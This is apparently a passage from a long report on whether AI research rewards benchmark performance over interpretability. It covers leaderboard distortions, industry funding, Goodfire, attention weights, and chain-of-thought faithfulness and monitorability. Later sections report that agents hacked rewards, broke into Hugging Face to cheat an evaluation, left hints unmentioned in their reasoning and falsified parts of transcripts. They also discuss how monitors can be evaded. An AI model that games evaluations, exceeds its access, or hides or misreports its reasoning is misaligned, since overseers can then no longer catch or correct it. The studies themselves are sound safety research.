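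Checking that the rank reflects the model's quality is harder. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) documented systematic distortions, which *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) summarises. Some companies had privately tested many variants of a model and published only the best result. Arena also showed closed commercial models to voters more often than open ones and removed fewer of them, which gave the closed models' developers more data on what Arena's voters like. These practices produced models that were fitted to Arena and ranked higher than their general quality warranted.

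Private testing can raise a rank even if no variant is better than the others. Suppose a company enters ten variants of equal quality, and chance moves each one's rating up or down with a standard deviation of 10 points. The highest of the ten ratings will on average be about 15 points too high. A university group that enters only one model doesn't get this advantage.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* is fairly generous to Arena's organisers. It notes that Arena began as a leaderboard with academic sponsors, that running one takes a great deal of work, and that the problems, which it describes as fixable, may have built up through a series of concessions to large providers. *Why machines will still not rule the world* is harsher, and concludes that such leaderboards measure how persuasive an answer is to typical users. That goes further than the evidence, because unequal access can distort a ranking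 whatever the voters are responding to. More important for academic research, finding out how far a public rank could be trusted took a separate investigation, which a reviewer with a few hours per paper cannot carry out.

### How reviewers use scores

Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, explain why reviewers would want a shortcut. A large conference accepts about a quarter of its submissions, and near the cut-off reviewers have to compare papers that have little in common, such as a new dataset with a thin evaluation and a careful experiment on a narrow topic. These comparisons have no correct answer, and reviewers make them unpaid. People faced with a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. "Does it beat the state of the art?" is among the easiest, because the *state of the art* (SOTA) is the best result published so far.

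Rogers and Augenstein list "results not surpassing SOTA" among the most problematic shortcuts. They accept that an engineering paper should improve on earlier methods, but say the improvement could be in efficiency or interpretability instead of accuracy. Because a rival group may publish a better score before the reviews come back, the shortcut also forces authors to hurry, which leaves them less time to find out why a method works. Careers depend on the outcome of peer review, since hiring and grant committees use acceptance at selective conferences as a sign of quality.

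The organisers of EMNLP 2020 warned reviewers against most of the shortcuts on the list, and ACL's guidance for reviewers now treats "not state of the art" as a poor reason to reject a paper. Organisers probably wrote these rules because some reviewers were taking such shortcuts, but the rules don't show how often reviewers break them or how many papers they reject as a result. Rogers and Augenstein also argue from experience. When they searched ACL's archive, they found only four conference papers about peer review, and none that tested one reviewing policy against another.

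Editors could easily test the shortcut's effect by sending some reviewers a paper whose method narrowly beats the best published score, and sending others the same paper with the score slightly lowered. In a comparable 1982 study, psychologists resubmitted twelve published articles, under invented names, to the journals that had printed them. Reviewers rejected many of them, citing flawed methods. Nobody appears to have run such a test with benchmark scores, so the size of the effect on language-processing papers is unknown.

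Other reviewer shortcuts on the list, such as favouring fashionable topics, may have helped interpretability. In the two years before Rogers and Augenstein wrote, more than 150 studies analysed or modified BERT alone. An analysis of a famous model could benefit from that model's popularity without beating any score. Rogers and Augenstein also recommend that conferences give analysis papers their own acceptance quotas, so that they compete only with one another. ACL's interpretability and analysis track partly does this, and its rapid growth suggests that the SOTA shortcut has not kept such papers out.

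### What papers present as valuable

In *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research*, Birhane, Kalluri and colleagues (2021) studied what machine learning researchers value by reading 100 of the most cited NeurIPS and ICML papers from 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019. In each paper's abstract, introduction, discussion and conclusion, six researchers marked every sentence that presented some quality as desirable. They started with seven ethical principles and user rights, and added other values as they found them. In total, they annotated more than 3,500 sentences.

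| Value | Share of the 100 papers |
|---|---|
| Performance | 96% |
| Generalization | 89% |
| Building on past work | 88% |
| Quantitative evidence | 85% |
| Efficiency | 84% |
| Novelty | 77% |

In a side experiment, Birhane and colleagues trained a classifier for every value that had at least 20 sentences. Interpretability did not have enough, so it appeared in fewer than 20 of the 3,500. "Understanding (for researchers)" did, and its sentences include one from a paper that set out to explain why batch normalization, a popular training technique, works so well. Influential papers sometimes offered insight, but usually into training methods and seldom into how a particular model reaches its outputs.

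The 96 per cent figure includes any paper with a single sentence that presents performance as desirable, and even a paper devoted to explaining a model will usually mention how well the model does. One of the sentences that Birhane and colleagues print as a random example of performance says that it is worth examining *why* a certain method performs so well. Another praises a benchmark for the "substantial headroom" between a strong model and people, which GLUE ran out of. Pairs of annotators agreed moderately well on which values a paper contained and much better on which values were most common overall, so the ranking is more trustworthy than any single percentage.

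Birhane and colleagues chose conference papers partly because authors write them to win over reviewers. The papers should therefore show what authors believe reviewers want, which is close to the evidence needed to support the claim about incentives. But an author who simply cares about accuracy would write the same sentences, so we cannot tell from the study which motive an author had.

Jiang, August and colleagues (2025), in *Automatic Detection of Research Values from Scientific Abstracts Across Computer Science Subfields*, extended the idea to 226,600 abstracts from 2013 to 2022. They labelled 1,032 sentences by hand for ten values, then used the results to build word lists that detect each value automatically. The ten values include understanding but not interpretability. Abstracts in AI fields such as computer vision stressed performance, generalizability and novelty. Papers on computer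 architecture and operating systems also stressed performance, so this emphasis is not unique to machine learning. Between 2013 and 2022, AI abstracts mentioned seven of the ten values increasingly often, which looks more like authors learning to promote their work in more ways than like a turn towards scores.

For *To Build Our Future, We Must Know Our Past*, Gururaja, Bertsch and colleagues (2023) held long interviews with 26 language-processing researchers of varying seniority about the culture and incentives of their field. The interviewees described many developments as cycles the field had been through before, but saw changes in benchmark culture as new. Such interviews can show which pressures researchers notice, but 26 people are too few to establish how often those pressures decide what someone works on.

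None of these studies documents a researcher dropping an interpretability project to chase a score. One way to look for this effect would be to follow researchers through their careers. If they work on benchmarks mainly because they need to get papers accepted, they should do less benchmark work once they have a permanent job. Jiang and colleagues hope to find out whether the values in abstracts vary with the authors' seniority, which would partly test this.

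### The case for chasing scores

Many researchers would reply that chasing scores is right, whatever the incentives, because human understanding has been a bad guide to what works. Sutton (2019) makes the best-known version of this argument in *The Bitter Lesson*. Computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper, so massively more of it becomes available over a period slightly longer than a typical research project. Researchers who want results sooner build their own knowledge of the subject into their systems. This helps for a while, but general methods that can use the extra computation, mainly search and learning, then overtake those systems.

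One of Sutton's examples is chess. The program that beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997 relied on massive search, which dismayed most computer chess researchers, who had tried to use human understanding of the game. The same pattern appears in a well-known joke from IBM's speech recognition group, that its system improved every time they fired a linguist. Sutton also concludes that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", and that designers should stop looking for simple ways to think about things like space and objects and instead build systems that can discover the complexity for themselves.

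This makes a strong case against putting interpretability first. A researcher who insists on understanding a method will tend to choose methods that people can understand, and by Sutton's account those methods lose. Benchmark scores show this regardless of what researchers prefer, whereas a satisfying explanation can be wrong for years without anybody noticing. Understanding can also come after invention, as LeCun argues it often does. The telescope dates from 1608 and the theory of optics from the second half of that century, and people built steam engines long before the science of thermodynamics existed.

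But Sutton's lesson is about what designers should build into a system. A researcher can accept it, train a network by the most general method available, and then study what the network has learned. Sutton's remark about irredeemable complexity is a more serious problem for interpretability, because if a trained network is as complex as a mind, any short explanation of it will leave a lot out. Such an explanation could still be useful, as a map is, but we can't tell from the history of chess programs whether useful explanations exist.

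The essay is also an awkward defence of leaderboards, because Sutton criticises researchers for seeking short-term improvements, and leaderboards encourage this by rewarding whoever holds the top score this month. A general method that will perform best in ten years may score lower than a specialised trick today, and a reviewer who checks only for state-of-the-art results will then reject the general method.

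*Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning* (2019) raises the more basic objection that calling deep learning the most effective approach assumes a particular choice of what counts as effective. Deep learning typically looks better when judged by predictive accuracy than by robustness or interpretability, and it does best where data and computing power are plentiful. The objection is right, but it matters less where the score measures something people plainly want. Most people who dictate a letter, for example, would not accept more errors in return for a system they could understand.

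People might still want someone to understand a system when it fails. Church and Liberman point out that neural networks work surprisingly well most of the time and surprisingly badly now and then. They quote text-to-speech researchers who got impressive demonstrations from networks trained to do the whole job in one piece, but expected them to make embarrassing errors on arbitrary text, which would be hard to fix in such a system. Software engineers generally test both the whole program and its parts. Benchmarks like GLUE mostly test the model as a whole, so they can show that it has failed but give its developers little idea where to look for the cause.

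## What AI companies pay for and what they publish

A company that improves its language model can charge more for it or take customers from its rivals. Customers notice when a model writes better code, and they don't need to know why it does. An explanation of how the model works brings in money only if somebody will pay for it or it leads to a better, cheaper or safer product. Companies are therefore likely to spend far more on performance than on interpretability. They also own most of the computing power and fund many academics, so their priorities may affect university research too.

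OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit that wanted to be "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 it became a "capped-profit" company so that it could spend more on computing power and staff.

### Industry's share of AI research

In 2023, three researchers, including Neil Thompson of MIT, measured how far AI research had moved into companies. The share of papers at leading AI conferences with at least one industry author rose from 22 per cent in 2000 to 38 per cent in 2020. Companies' share of the largest models, which need a lot of computing power, rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021. Companies, alone or with universities, held the best score on leading benchmarks 62 per cent of the time before 2017 and 91 per cent of the time from 2020. Thompson said in an account by MIT Sloan, the university's business school, that academics were being priced out.

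In 2021, companies worldwide spent more than $340 billion on AI, although much of that surely went on things other than research. By comparison, American government agencies outside defence allocated $1.5 billion to AI, and the European Commission planned to spend about $1.2 billion.

Companies still dominate model building, producing over 90 per cent of notable models according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field. Notable models are a broader group than the largest models, so this figure does not mean that the companies' share has fallen since 2021.

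The share of new American AI PhDs who went into industry rose from 21 per cent in 2004 to almost 70 per cent in 2020. But a summary of the *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* describes a reversal, in which the number of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada grew by 22 per cent from 2022 to 2024 and the new graduates took jobs in academia. Universities can apparently still attract researchers, even if they cannot provide the computers needed to train a leading model.

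### Company money in universities

In *The Elephant in the Room*, Abdalla, Wahle and colleagues (2023) searched 78,187 natural language processing papers for authors at the 100 largest technology companies on a New York Stock Exchange list. The share of papers with such an author rose from 5 per cent in 2017 to 14 per cent in 2022. At the EMNLP conference it reached one paper in four. The true share must be higher, because the list left out private companies such as OpenAI.

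The team also read the CVs of 681 people who had published at ACL in 2022. Of the faculty members with information online, 66 per cent had received industry funding at some point. The figure was 72 per cent in the United States, 69 per cent in China and 38 per cent in Europe. Among students, 74 per cent had won an industry scholarship or done an internship at a company, and the figure was 65 per cent even in Europe. These percentages could be too high or too low, because people with many company ties may be more or less willing than others to advertise them.

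Abdalla and colleagues found that some companies publish on topics close to their products. Salesforce focuses on dialogue systems, and Alphabet, which owns Google Translate, does a lot of work on machine translation. The study did not test whether academics who take money from a company then do more work on its topics. Companies could also influence academics indirectly. *Who is leading in AI?* (2023) cites a finding that papers involving companies receive about twice as many citations as others, so an academic who wants citations has some reason to work on what companies work on. Part of that gap may reflect the companies' larger models and better-known names.

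The concentration of computing power could even help interpretability research. A professor who cannot afford to train a large model may be able to afford to study one whose weights a company has released, and the many papers about Google's BERT suggest that many did. Outsiders can study a closed model's outputs but not its activations, so much of mechanistic interpretability is possible only for the company's own staff and people it gives access to.

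### What companies keep to themselves

In 2017, Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for anyone to use. But in April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, had tightened its vetting of papers and put a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI.

Other laboratories also disclose less than they used to. The United Nations University lists OpenAI, Anthropic and Google among the developers that no longer disclose details such as the training code, size, dataset and training time of some of their most resource-intensive models. In a graph in Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, the reported sizes of the largest models stay near a trillion weights for three years, while training compute, which outsiders can estimate independently, keeps rising. The leading laboratories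 had stopped reporting sizes, so anyone who looked only at the reported figures would wrongly conclude that models had stopped growing.

Paper counts can mislead in the same way. Suppose a laboratory runs 90 projects on performance and 10 on interpretability. It publishes a fifth of the performance projects, because its rivals could copy the rest, and four fifths of the interpretability projects. Outsiders see 18 papers on performance and 8 on interpretability, and conclude that interpretability makes up 31 per cent of the laboratory's research when the real share is 10 per cent.

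Nobody outside the companies knows what share of their research they publish. They probably withhold performance results more often than interpretability results, because a rival can use a better training method at once and usually gains less from an explanation of somebody else's model. A company might still hold back an interpretability result, for example because it reveals how a model was built or makes the model look bad.

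### Goodfire, a company that sells interpretability

Rudin saw no clear way to make money from a model that anyone can read and copy. Goodfire instead charges for making other people's models easier to understand. Eric Ho, who had run a recruiting start-up, founded the San Francisco company in 2024 with his former colleague Dan Balsam and Tom McGrath, who had started DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team. It is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose.

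Goodfire offered practical benefits from the start. In *Goodfire raises $7M seed*, Deng (2024) described a product that would help developers debug models and edit their behaviour, which she compared to brain surgery, and would reduce the need for expensive retraining. By the time of *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* in 2025, the company had a platform called Ember, which gave users access to a model's internals so that they could shape its behaviour and improve its performance. Anthropic was among the investors, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called mechanistic interpretability one of the best bets for making neural networks understandable and steerable.

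Goodfire raised another $150 million in February 2026, at a valuation of $1.25 billion. Its *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* gives two main uses for the company's tools. The first is "intentional design", which means finding out what a model is doing, correcting it and monitoring it in use. For example, Goodfire used interpretability while training a language model and halved the model's hallucinations, or false statements presented as fact. The second is scientific discovery. Goodfire studied a biological model built by another company, Prima Mente, and identified a new class of biomarkers for detecting Alzheimer's disease.

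Some later work is closer to quality control. Developers often train a model on pairs of better and worse answers, which can teach it unwanted behaviors. In September 2026, Ai2, a non-profit institute that publishes its models and training data, described how Goodfire had traced such behaviors to individual training examples and tested fixes that kept the model's broader gains in capability. Goodfire could do this because Ai2's training process was fully open.

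Named commercial customers are harder to find. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Goodfire raises $150M Series B at $1.25B valuation to enhance AI interpretability* (2026), which is not a strong source, mentions work with Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, on detecting personal information in text in several languages. Goodfire names partners such as Microsoft, the Mayo Clinic and the Arc Institute in its funding announcements, but gives no revenue figures. The valuation reflects what investors expect interpretability to be worth, so it gives little indication of what customers pay for it now.

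### The talks with OpenAI

In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, while looking for a way to cheat on an evaluation. Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) cites this as an example of *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended. Goodfire found a signal in models' activations that accompanies reward hacking, and trained probes to detect it. It presented the probes as an efficient way to catch the behaviour in real time.

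OpenAI had an obvious use for such tools. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, OpenAI's staff spent the summer trying to understand how its AI had caused security breaches inside and outside the company. Meanwhile, its leaders, including chief executive Sam Altman, spoke with Goodfire several times and explored buying it for more than $5 billion, at least four times its February valuation.

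Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Goodfire reportedly turned OpenAI down because it thought it could be more valuable otherwise. The two companies are nevertheless working together. On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Goodfire as one of four outside groups that would examine its models and safeguards from within the company. Goodfire's main task is to monitor and debug training runs and help with alignment. Its findings are primarily for OpenAI's researchers, but it will also publish some of them.

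Mowshowitz thinks this arrangement looks a lot like contract work. If he is right, it is better evidence of demand for debugging than for independent certification. A certifier's report has to convince people who don't trust the developer, and it may be less convincing if the certifier also helps the developer fix its models.

### Does anyone pay for understanding itself?

Suppose a bank's chatbot gives 2,000 wrong answers a year, and each one costs the bank $50. A tool that halves the errors saves $50,000 a year, and the bank should be willing to pay up to that amount whether or not anyone there understands how the tool works. A complete explanation of the chatbot saves nothing if it doesn't reduce the errors. If extra training data would halve the errors for $20,000, the bank should buy the data instead.

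Most of what Goodfire sells fits this pattern. Reducing hallucinations, cleaning training data and detecting reward hacking all improve a product, and in each case Goodfire competes with methods that involve no interpretability. These uses may also require only a partial understanding of the model. For example, a probe can detect reward hacking without revealing how the model came to do it.

Commercial use of interpretability could make models harder to understand. If developers train a model to change a signal that they read from its activations, the model may lose the signal but keep the bad behaviour. Goodfire halved a model's hallucination rate with this kind of training, but a customer who cares only about that rate has little reason to check whether the signal still tracks hallucinations.

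Scientific discovery is the best candidate for an exception. A biologist who studies a model of DNA may want to know what the model has learned, because it could be something no person knows yet. The explanation is then the product, though the buyer values the model only as a source of knowledge about something else, such as Alzheimer's disease. A similar market for what a chatbot has learned about English grammar seems unlikely.

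Investors seem more willing than customers to pay for basic research. Goodfire still does such research, and has told investors that the field would not exist without it. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, Altman was particularly interested during the talks in the work of Nick Cammarata, a Goodfire researcher. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* argues that people can now understand most neurons in modern models, which is a claim about how networks work rather than a product. OpenAI presumably hoped the work would become useful, but companies fund a lot of basic research for that reason.

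The incentive claim therefore needs qualifying for companies. The market does reward interpretability, generously for a two-year-old company, but mainly where it is expected to improve or repair a model or lead to a discovery. An explanation that only showed the public that a model is unsafe would be valuable to many people, but the model's developer might pay to avoid it.

### How the money compares

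Goodfire has announced $207 million of funding in three rounds. Quartz, using Stanford's 2026 figures, puts American private investment in AI at $285.9 billion. The Information's *OpenAI’s Next Round* reports early talks that could value OpenAI at $1.2 trillion or more.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Goodfire's funding, August 2024 to February 2026 | $207 million |
| Goodfire's valuation, February 2026 | $1.25 billion |
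| Price OpenAI considered paying for Goodfire | more than $5 billion |
| American private investment in AI, 2025 | $285.9 billion |
| OpenAI's possible valuation, 2026 | $1.2 trillion or more |

Goodfire's total funding is less than 0.1 per cent of one year's American investment. OpenAI's possible valuation is almost a thousand times Goodfire's, and buying Goodfire for $5 billion would have cost OpenAI about 0.4 per cent of its own value.

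These ratios exaggerate the difference in research effort. Investment in AI pays for data centres, chips and sales staff as well as research, and interpretability needs much less hardware than training a leading model. The figures also leave out academic grants and the interpretability teams at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, whose budgets are not public and may together exceed Goodfire's. But some of Goodfire's money goes into making models perform better, so not all of it should count as spending on interpretability. For a fair comparison, the big laboratories would have to disclose how many researchers and how much computing power they assign to each kind of work.

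## Explanations that came free with better models: attention weights and chain of thought

Some techniques that raise performance also produce something people can read as a possible explanation of the model, even if the researchers weren't working on interpretability. The two best-known examples are attention weights, which seem to show which words a model relied on, and *chain of thought*, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. If people could trust either as an explanation, the claim that interpretability is neglected would be much weaker, because work on performance would also have been helping researchers understand models.

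### What an attention weight is

In early neural translation systems, one network converted a sentence into a fixed-length list of numbers, and a second network produced the translation from that list. These systems translated long sentences badly. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) gave the second network access to the activations for every word of the original, which it combined in new proportions before producing each word of the translation. These proportions are the *attention weights*.

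Suppose the system is translating "the black cat" into French and is about to write "chat". It gives each English word a relevance score, perhaps 0 for "the", 1 for "black" and 3 for "cat", and turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = exp(score of j) / Σ exp(score of k)

The weights are then 0.042, 0.114 and 0.844. The system multiplies each word's activations by its weight and adds up the results. If each word had a single activation, say 2, 5 and 10, the sum would be about 9.1, mostly from "cat". Real systems have hundreds or thousands of activations per word, and they learn how to compute the scores during training.

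Among models trained on sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. Bahdanau and colleagues also printed the weights as grids, with English words along one side, French words along the other, and brighter squares for larger weights. The model was trained without labels showing which words corresponded, but the grid for "European Economic Area" showed it matching "zone" with "Area" and then working backwards through the other two words, as French word order requires.

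The transformer, published in 2017, relies on attention throughout. Its inventors wanted better and faster translation, and mentioned more interpretable models as a possible "side benefit". Other researchers took up the suggestion. Palikhe and colleagues list two tools for displaying BERT's attention weights, BertViz and exBERT, among explanation methods for language models.

### The dispute over attention as explanation

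Any bilingual reader can check whether "zone" corresponds to "Area", but it is much harder to check whether the word with the largest attention weight caused a model to call a film review negative. A picture that highlights the word "waste" is plausible, meaning it convinces people, but it may not be faithful to how the model reached its answer.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued that if attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of which words mattered, and different weights should lead to different predictions. They tested this mainly on recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time, using tasks such as classifying reviews and answering questions. To check for agreement, they compared the weights with the effect of deleting each word and with how much the output changed when a word's input changed slightly, and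 often found only weak correlations.

Then they kept the rest of each trained network fixed and changed the attention weights, either by shuffling them or by searching for the most different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They often found such weights. For one review that called a film a waste of time, two very different sets of attention weights both gave a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. Hospital notes labelled for diabetes were an exception. Shuffling did change those predictions, probably because a few words nearly settle the diagnosis.

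The weights might matter so little because a recurrent network has already passed information from word to word by the time it computes them, so the activations for different words can be much alike. If the three activations in the translation example had been 9.9, 10 and 10, any choice of weights would have given a mix between 9.9 and 10.

Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that a network learns its attention weights together with everything else, so weights swapped in for a single review may be weights that no trained model would compute. They therefore trained whole models to imitate the original predictions with attention as different as possible. They then gave both sets of weights to a simpler network that could not pass information between words. On most datasets, the original weights helped this network more, so they did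 contain information about which words mattered.

They also gave every word an equal weight, and found that on some datasets this barely lowered the score. Attention added very little to the score on those datasets, so they could not show whether it explains predictions when a model needs it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter also objected that a prediction can have several explanations, so finding a second one does not refute the first. How much this helps the case for attention weights depends on what the explanation is for. A film critic may be content with one sensible reason among several, but an auditor who suspects that a model uses race needs to know what it actually used. Attention weights that could have been quite different without changing the prediction are poor evidence of that.

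Both papers studied networks with a single layer of attention. GPT-3, from 2020, has 96 layers with 96 sets of attention weights in each, or 9,216 sets for every token. A reader who searches that many sets for one that makes sense will probably find one, even if it doesn't reflect how the model produced its output.

### Chain of thought as a way to raise scores

Chain of thought is easier to read than a grid of attention weights because it is ordinary prose. It also began as a way to improve results. People often prompt a language model with a few example questions and their answers. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) added the working to each example, so that the model would write out its own working before it answered. With eight such examples and no further training, Google's PaLM solved 56.9 per cent of the problems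 in GSM8K, a benchmark of school arithmetic, up from 17.9 per cent.

Wei and colleagues listed interpretability as one of the advantages of chain-of-thought prompting, calling the written steps "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model". They added that fully describing the computation behind an answer remained an open question.

Two of their checks suggest that the text does contribute to the answer. When the model wrote a row of dots instead of reasoning, it did about as well as with no chain of thought, so the benefit did not come simply from producing more tokens. It also gained nothing from writing its reasoning after the answer. In a third check, they read 50 chains of thought from another Google model, LaMDA, that ended in correct answers, and all but two were sound. This is weaker evidence of faithfulness than it looks, because the model may have reached those answers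 in a different way.

### Testing the reasoning with planted hints

To test whether written reasoning leaves out what caused an answer, researchers can ask a model the same question twice, once with a hint that should be irrelevant. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint very probably caused the switch, and the researchers can check whether the reasoning mentions it.

In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) added hints to the prompts they gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 on 13 kinds of reasoning task. In some prompts the user suggested an answer, and in others the example questions had their options rearranged so that the right one was always (A). These hints lowered accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. Of the 426 explanations they read for answers that had followed a hint, only one mentioned it.

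The models generally gave a reason other than the hint. One task was to judge whether a sentence about the footballer Wayne Rooney shooting from outside the eighteen was plausible. Without a hint, the model reasoned that shooting from outside the 18-yard box is part of football and judged the sentence plausible. With the hint, it reasoned that "eighteen" probably referred to a yard line in another sport and judged the sentence implausible. A reader who saw only the second explanation would have thought the model knew little about football.

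Those models had not gone through extensive training to reason. Later *reasoning models* do, by reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards the model for reaching good answers after a long chain of thought. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) tested two of them in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggestion and an answer hidden in the question's metadata, and computed

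faithfulness = (switches to the hinted answer that the reasoning attributes to the hint) / (all switches to the hinted answer)

with a correction for answers that would have changed by chance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 25 per cent and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Both did worse on harder questions. Brevity was not the reason for the omissions, because the unfaithful chains were longer on average than the faithful ones.

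Chen and colleagues also tested whether more reinforcement learning would make the chain of thought more faithful. Faithfulness rose at first, then levelled off at 28 per cent on one benchmark and 20 per cent on the other. The training rewarded correct answers, which a model can produce even if its chain of thought leaves out some of what influenced them.

These percentages do not show that three quarters of all written reasoning is misleading. Copying a hinted answer takes almost no work, so the model could do it without writing anything about it. But a model that can't do a long calculation without writing it down must put at least part of it in text that people can read.

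### The case for a fragile opportunity

This difference is central to *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), which researchers from several rival laboratories wrote together. *Monitorability* is how well an observer can detect a property of a model's behaviour by reading its reasoning or outputs. The observer is usually a second language model, called a monitor, because the agents write too much for people to read.

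A transformer does a fixed number of computation steps for each token. If a task needs a longer sequence of steps, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person does long division on paper. A complicated enough plan to do something harmful would then have to appear in the text. Models also tend to write down what they are doing on easier tasks, even when they don't need to.

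Korbak and colleagues accept that this kind of monitoring will miss some misbehaviour, as every known method of overseeing AI does, and recommend using it alongside other methods. Their main concern is that developers could lose it without meaning to. Reinforcement learning that rewards only results does nothing to keep a model's reasoning clear to people, and training the model to make its reasoning look good could make that reasoning less truthful. New designs might also let models reason in activations instead of words. They therefore ask developers to consider how their decisions affect monitorability.

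### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI did measure it, and in September 2026 it reported a decline. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares the company's new model with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In each test, Astra or Sol performed a task, and a monitor had to answer a question about what the model had done. Some tests were like the hint experiments. Others asked which steps a model had taken to solve a problem, or whether it had cheated on a coding task. The score depends on how many real cases the monitor catches and how many innocent ones it clears:

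g-mean² = true positive rate × true negative rate

A monitor that catches 80 per cent of the cheating and clears 90 per cent of the honest work scores 0.72, while one that flags all work as cheating scores 0.

When the monitor could read only the chain of thought, it scored lower on Astra than on Sol at most lengths of reasoning. It also generally scored lower on Astra when it could read everything. When it could see only actions and outputs, it scored higher on Astra, although OpenAI attributes some of that improvement to quirks of the tests.

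Most of the decline came from Astra's shorter chains of thought, more of which were empty or nearly so. Where Astra wrote as much as Sol, the gap largely closed in several tests. But in a test built on health questions, a planted change to the prompt shifted Astra's answers while the reasoning gave what looked like an independent justification, the same pattern Turpin and colleagues found in 2023. However, Astra's final answers in that test acknowledged the planted information more often than Sol's did. In a coding test, Sol's reasoning tended to describe a workaround as bypassing a constraint, while Astra's tended to describe it as ordinary tidying of the code. OpenAI does not regard this as proof of deliberate concealment.

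OpenAI also measured *controllability*, a model's ability to follow instructions about the form of its reasoning, such as using only lowercase letters. A low score is reassuring because it suggests that the model would also struggle to shape its reasoning for a monitor. Longer reasoning is harder to control, so models have to be compared at similar lengths. Among chains of thought between 750 and 1,250 tokens long, Astra followed the instruction in 60.9 per cent, Sol in 16.1 per cent and the older GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7 per cent.

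OpenAI's public summaries make the decline sound narrower than it was. The launch announcement bases the finding on tests in which Astra was explicitly asked to evade monitoring, and the *Safety overview* (2026) says the findings are "largely" of this kind. But the results for short and empty chains of thought come from tests in which nobody asked Astra to hide anything. For anyone who relies on the reasoning in ordinary use, these results are more worrying than those from the evasion tests.

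However, OpenAI found that Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour. A less monitorable model might receive fewer flags even if it behaved no better, so the two findings are not entirely independent. The higher scores for monitors that saw only actions are some reason to think the improvement is real.

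### Solving more without writing

OpenAI was still investigating why monitorability fell. It was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the content of the reasoning during training, and quite confident that a design change had not caused the rise in controllability. Controllability rose largely during reinforcement learning, alongside a growing ability to solve problems without any written reasoning.

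Anthropic has seen a similar change in its own models. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and gives this as one reason for a change in the team's priorities.

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues found in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that the length of task models can complete without any chain of thought has doubled roughly every year. With written reasoning allowed, it has doubled every few months. If "a few" means four, the longest tasks models can do with written reasoning grow eightfold in a year, while the longest they can do without it only double. The hardest tasks would then depend increasingly on written reasoning, which fits OpenAI's observation that Astra still seems to struggle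 to conceal the reasoning that complex tasks need.

But safety depends on what a model can do without writing out its reasoning. Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggest that this ability may have grown about tenfold with Astra. At the usual rate of one doubling a year, that growth would take more than three years. If the estimate is right, some misbehaviour that once required visible planning may no longer require it.

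This complicates the claim that performance trades off against interpretability. In 2022, making a model write out its steps raised its score and gave people something to read, so both improved together, because models at the time needed to write out the steps to score higher. A model that reaches the same answer in fewer tokens is cheaper and faster, so its developer has a commercial reason to prefer it. Performance and readable reasoning began to diverge without anyone at OpenAI having to choose one over the other.

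### What written reasoning has caught

The best reply to these doubts is that written reasoning has been useful in practice. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, used it to find reward hacking in the training of a reasoning model. The model had learned to pass coding tests without solving the problems, and it often stated this intention in its reasoning. A monitor using GPT-4o, a weaker model than the one being monitored, caught 95 per cent of the hacks when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions.

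This record is hard to dismiss even though three quarters of hints went unmentioned. When the reasoning contains a plan to cheat, investigators have a strong lead, so monitoring is useful even if it misses some cases. Clean reasoning is much weaker evidence that a model is behaving well, and the hint experiments mainly count against treating it as proof.

Written reasoning could also have helped in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that its chain-of-thought monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. The monitor was not running at the time, so this is OpenAI's own estimate. Afterwards, outside investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, worked largely from about 1,300 transcripts of what the agents had written. They could not query the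 main model, and Henry points out that their report contains no analysis of its activations. The investigators found that the agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the transcripts they evaluated, all on a small scale, but they would have had much less evidence without the transcripts.

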